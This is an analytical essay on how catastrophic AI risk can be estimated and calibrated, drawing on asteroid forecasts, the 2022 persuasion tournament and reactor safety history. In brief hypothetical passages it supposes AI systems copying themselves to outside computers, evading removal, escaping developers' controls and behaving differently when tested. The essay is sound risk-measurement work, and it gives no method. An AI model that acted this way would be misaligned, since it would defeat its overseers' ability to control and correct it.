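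It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth to rise and then collapse. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a strip of space 100 times as wide as the Earth, and that the Earth lies somewhere in that strip. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shrink the strip to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. If further observations shrink the strip again and the Earth falls outside it, the chance drops almost to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes the same process, in which a growing share of the possible orbits led to an impact until new data ruled out nearly all of those impact orbits.

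The later miss does not show that 3.1% was a mistake, since an asteroid with that chance of impact should miss about 97 times in 100. The public could follow the changes partly because astronomers knew when better evidence would arrive. A bright Moon had prevented observations for about a week, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate changed within days after they resumed.

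### What AI forecasters would need

Astronomers compute an asteroid's orbit from observations and the laws of motion. Their impact probabilities can still be wrong by a factor of ten or more, as Chesley and colleagues acknowledge, though the error is usually much smaller. NASA's estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1%, and the European Space Agency's (ESA's) peaked at 2.8%. By contrast, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 in the persuasion tournament was about eight times the superforecasters'. No known equation can convert an AI model's test results into a probability that people lose control of it.

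The Palermo scale also needs a background rate, and most AI catastrophes don't have one. Biological attacks come closest to having one. In the biosecurity survey described earlier, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with more skilled language models. Dividing the second figure by the first, as the Palermo formula does, gives a relative risk of 5 and a Palermo value of +0.7. But the 0.3% is itself an expert judgement, so the result is much less reliable than one based on craters. For loss of control over AI, nobody has even a rough background rate, because the danger does not exist without advanced AI.

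The remaining terms are also uncertain for AI. An asteroid's orbit gives the exact day of a possible impact, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have to choose a period. Astronomers can usually estimate an asteroid's mass to within a factor of about two from its brightness, and its speed much more precisely, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill a million people or several billion.

New evidence about AI is also harder to interpret than new evidence about asteroids. More observations of an asteroid nearly always settle whether it will hit Earth, and observing it does not change its course. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the developer may have trained a stronger model by the time evaluators finish.

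AI risk assessors could still copy the Torino scale's practice of attaching advice to a rating. An assessor who rates the risk of biological misuse "low", for example, could also name the officials who need to act, the date of the next laboratory trial and the result that would raise the rating to "medium".

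## Whether estimates of an unobserved catastrophe can be calibrated

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no track record that others can check, unlike astronomers who give many asteroids a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A short calculation shows how long it would take to build one.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose two forecasters answer the same independent questions about rare disasters, and one always says 1% while the other always says 0.1%. They get nearly the same Brier score, because it squares errors that are already tiny. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalises a confident mistake much more heavily. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

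| Outcome | Score for saying 1% | Score for saying 0.1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | ln 0.99 = −0.01005 | ln 0.999 = −0.00100 | 0.00905 in favour of 0.1% |
| Disaster | ln 0.01 = −4.605 | ln 0.001 = −6.908 | 2.303 in favour of 1% |

The difference between the forecasters' total scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the recorded outcomes. A ratio of 20 to 1 corresponds to a lead of ln 20, or about 2.996.

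If the true probability is 1%, the forecaster who says 1% gains 2.303 on one question in a hundred and loses 0.00905 on each of the others. The average gain per question is

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407.

Dividing 2.996 by 0.01407 gives about 213 questions. If the true probability is 0.1%, the other forecaster's average gain is

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674,

and the lead takes about 445 questions.

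These are averages, and luck matters a great deal when events are rare. The next table shows possible outcomes over 213 questions if the 1% estimate is right.

| Disasters in 213 questions | Chance of this | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.1%, by about 7 to 1 |
| One | 25% | 1%, by about 1.5 to 1 |
| Two | 27% | 1%, by about 15 to 1 |
| Three or more | 36% | 1%, by about 150 to 1 or more |

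Even after 213 questions, the better forecaster has only a 36% chance of being ahead by 20 to 1, and a 12% chance of being behind.

An AI catastrophe provides only one question on which to test forecasters' calibration. If one forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% and another gives 1%, a period without a catastrophe favours the lower figure by a factor of 1.009 (0.999/0.99). A minister who began with no preference between the forecasters would end up 50.2% confident in the lower figure. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, but too late for the minister to use that evidence. An event that can happen only once has an observed frequency of either 0 or 100%, and both outcomes are compatible with both forecasts.

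Waiting provides evidence very slowly. If the two figures were yearly probabilities, it would take 331 consecutive years without a catastrophe to favour the lower one by 20 to 1. Closer estimates are even harder to tell apart. If AIRO's 0.47% for a catastrophe by 2030 were right, it would take about 7,300 questions of that kind to favour it by 20 to 1 over the expert panel's 0.3%.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

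The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to get around this problem. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-run questions was correlated with particular views about the long run.

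Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
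| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap is widest in the near term, where the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. Waiting will do little to settle the disagreement. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe before the end of 2030 at 0.01% and the experts put it at 0.35%, so if none happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be only 1.003.

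Four months of debate did not close the gap either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions too distant for them to be embarrassed by the answer. The forecasts fit this explanation, since the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

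Participants have given more ordinary explanations for why the discussions didn't change more minds. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by the time they came. Better conversations might have produced more agreement, but that agreement would not have shown that anyone was right.

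The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the 3% figure may reflect the views of experts who were willing to spend months forecasting catastrophes. Forecasters who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear disasters, so some of the disagreement about AI may come from people's general sense of how dangerous the world is.

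The gap mattered less when participants divided an extra $10,000 among existential risks, since both groups gave AI the largest share. But superforecasters surveyed after the tournament put nuclear risk first when they divided $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

### What the short-run questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

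Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
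| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they were not independent. If they count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only between 2 and 4. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that assumes independence.

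The experts' advantage over superforecasters on AI did not extend to climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts may simply have expected faster technological change in general, which would have made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology.

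Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended current trends. This is a reason to be cautious about treating accuracy during quiet periods as evidence of skill. An algorithm that gives every unprecedented disaster a probability of 0% gets a perfect logarithmic score until one happens, when its score becomes minus infinity. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did no better than extending current trends.

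Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a minister cannot use their record to choose between 3% and 0.38%. The result also does not show that skill at answering such questions is unrelated to skill at estimating long-term risk, because 38 questions are a small sample and nobody knows which long-term estimates are right.

Feedback seems to improve forecasts of AI progress, but nobody can get that kind of feedback on forecasts of extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

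### The same question in percentages and in odds

Forecasters' answers can also depend on how researchers ask for a probability. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were close to the experts' figures of 6% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 3% for extinction from AI.

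In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the number X in "a 1-in-X chance". Respondents first saw ten examples, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

| Event by 2100 | Median answer in percentages | Median answer in odds, after examples | Ratio |
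|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A person with a settled opinion would give roughly the same answer both times. Most of the public probably had no figure in mind and based one on cues in the question. People asked for a percentage tend to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, while people shown examples about lightning and presidents tend to choose numbers in the millions.

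The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and the examples together, so its survey cannot show how much each contributed. Readers of its announcement suggested tests that would separate the two effects. One would give the same examples as percentages, with the lightning risk written as 0.0003%. Another would keep the odds but use more common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

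Nobody tested the tournament's own participants in this way. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among them, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely. But if the format change moved experts even a thousandth as far as it moved the public, their 3% would become 0.005%. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a research proposal, treats how to elicit probabilities as a separate design problem.

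The effect could change a risk's rating. If we ignore differences in period, the scale that Wisakanto and colleagues propose assigns level 9 to a 2% chance of extinction and level 6 to a 1-in-30-million chance. Expected deaths would be about 160 million in the first case and about 270 in the second.

Assessors who use expert estimates in a rating should publish the exact question, the answer format and any examples the experts saw. Better still, they could ask half the experts for percentages and half for odds, and show both medians in the rating if they fall in different bands. The MIT Delphi study could not have detected whether the answer format affected the estimates, because an expert who thought the risk was 1 in 30 million had no practical way to express that with 100 points.

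### What happened to the reactor estimates

Nuclear engineers once had a similar problem, and enough time has passed to check their estimate. In the early 1970s, no large commercial power reactor had suffered a meltdown, so nobody could estimate the risk by counting past ones. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used the step-by-step method that AI risk modellers have since adopted. His team examined two American plants and traced the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could melt a core. Added together, these gave a meltdown probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

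In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also found that the executive summary, which most people read instead of the full report, described the report poorly. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania two months later.

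The accident supported the modellers' findings about which kinds of weakness mattered, whatever the merits of their estimate of the total risk. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. In the accident, a valve stuck open, coolant leaked out and the operators misread what was happening.

The total is harder to judge. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would have produced about one melted core. Whether the record matches that depends heavily on which accidents count as core melts.

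| What to count | Observed | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| American reactors only, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |

Counting melted cores makes the study's figure look about five times too low, but that calculation assumes that cores melt independently, and at Fukushima a single tsunami cut off cooling to all three. The count also includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design unlike either of the plants in the study. The American record fits the estimate reasonably well, though it would also fit a rate several times higher. Regulators also required changes after Three Mile Island, so most of the later record comes from plants that were probably safer than those of 1975. Adding partial meltdowns in early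 and experimental reactors would make the study's estimate look worse.

After half a century, a careful model of a rare disaster looks accurate to within a factor of about five, though its margins of error were too narrow. AI risk modellers should expect to do less well. Reactor engineers had failure records for valves and pumps, and the physics they were modelling did not change. They also had many reactors to observe, whereas there is no comparable set of separate worlds in which to test advanced AI. Distinguishing a meltdown rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year from one of 1 in 2,000, at odds of 20 to 1, takes about 4,300 to 8,900 reactor-years on average, which 400 reactors accumulate in 11 to 22 years.

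### Questions that resolve sooner

Forecasters can look for indirect tests of their estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* notes that researchers have developed more methods for this kind of work but have applied them only "in a piecemeal fashion". One approach is to find an earlier event that should happen if the more worried forecasters are right.

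The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

Suppose the groups agreed on one warning sign, such as an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and evades removal for a month. These forecasts are invented, but they add up to the groups' actual totals.

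| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign by 2030 | 60% | 4% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 5% | 0.04% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

The record favours the concerned group's view of the next few years by 15 to 1 if the sign appears, and the sceptics' view by 2.4 to 1 if it does not. Either result is far more informative than a period without a catastrophe, which would favour the sceptics' overall figure by about 1.25 to 1 even if it lasted until 2100.

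But the test applies only to the first row. Once the sign has appeared, the concerned group's estimate is 30% and the sceptics' is 2%, and neither figure has been tested. The groups then disagree about whether people would recover control, rather than about whether AI systems will do something alarming.

Good warning signs may also be hard to find. In the persuasion tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes could do little to favour either group. One question that does divide superforecasters and experts is whether, by 2030, the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1. It would be evidence about the speed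 of AI progress and about Bostrom's judgement, but not about the danger.

### Conditional forecasts

According to Hadshar, superforecasters surveyed after the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Their median without that condition was 0.225%. For experts, the condition raised the median from 2% to 6%.

Researchers can check whether such answers are consistent without waiting for 2100. The overall probability must be at least as large as the chance of AGI multiplied by the risk if AGI arrives. Someone who says 0.225% overall and 1% with AGI therefore cannot consistently put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 22.5%. For an expert who gives the median answers, the limit is 33%. A forecaster who exceeds the limit has given inconsistent answers, which a minister's adviser could detect with simple arithmetic. The test works only on an individual's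 answers, since the medians in a group may come from different people.

But consistency is a weak test. Evaluators can test the conditional forecast itself only if its condition comes true, and even then they face the original problem of having too few catastrophes to check it against. In the biosecurity survey described earlier, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises, the condition is that a language model has certain skills, and evaluators can test for those. But even if the experts' conditional figure of 1.5% a year is right, it would take about 245 years of epidemic records, on average, to favour it over their baseline of 0.3% by 20 to 1.

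Conditional forecasts are still useful for finding out where people disagree. If two advisers estimate the same risk of catastrophe once AGI exists, they disagree about when AGI will arrive, and evidence on AI's progress could settle much of that disagreement.

### Scoring against other forecasters

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants scored higher the closer those predictions were to the group's actual forecasts.

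People who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of experts, a group of only five people, compared with 3% among all experts.

It is unclear whether superforecasters' better reciprocal scoring is a reason for a minister to trust their lower figures. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on short-run questions, but Hadshar cautions that nobody knows whether this holds for the long run. Superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while they and the experts were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one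 another for years, so they may simply know their friends' opinions.

Reciprocal scoring can reveal that someone misunderstands the other side. Karger and colleagues found, for example, that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. But the method cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If the organisers had used it for the Mathematical Olympiad question, the best scores would have gone to people who predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold, even though AI systems did win gold.

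### Near misses

In a near miss, the events that lead to a disaster begin but stop before it happens. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, whose reactor was similar to the one at Three Mile Island. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the problem in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, much the same fault led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. After the Lewis review, American regulators began to study such events systematically and estimate how close each had come to damaging a core.

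Multiplying the number of near misses in a year by the chance that each becomes a catastrophe gives an estimate of the yearly risk. Suppose AI systems evade their developers' controls 20 times in a year, and engineers stop them every time. If each evasion had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 2%. At 1 in 100,000, it would be 0.02%.

Counting escapes tests a forecast of how often they happen, and investigating them can show which safeguards worked. But the count is very little help in estimating the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe. Twenty escapes without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above about 14% per escape, and both figures in the example are far below that. Reactor engineers could fill this gap by calculating which other parts would have had to fail, but nobody has a tested model of how an escaped AI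 system would cause mass death.

The number of reported near misses also depends on how carefully people look. A developer that improves its monitoring may report more escapes even as its systems become safer, and one that stops monitoring will report none. For the count to be useful evidence, developers would have to publish how many systems they monitored, for how long, and what share of deliberately staged escapes their monitoring caught.
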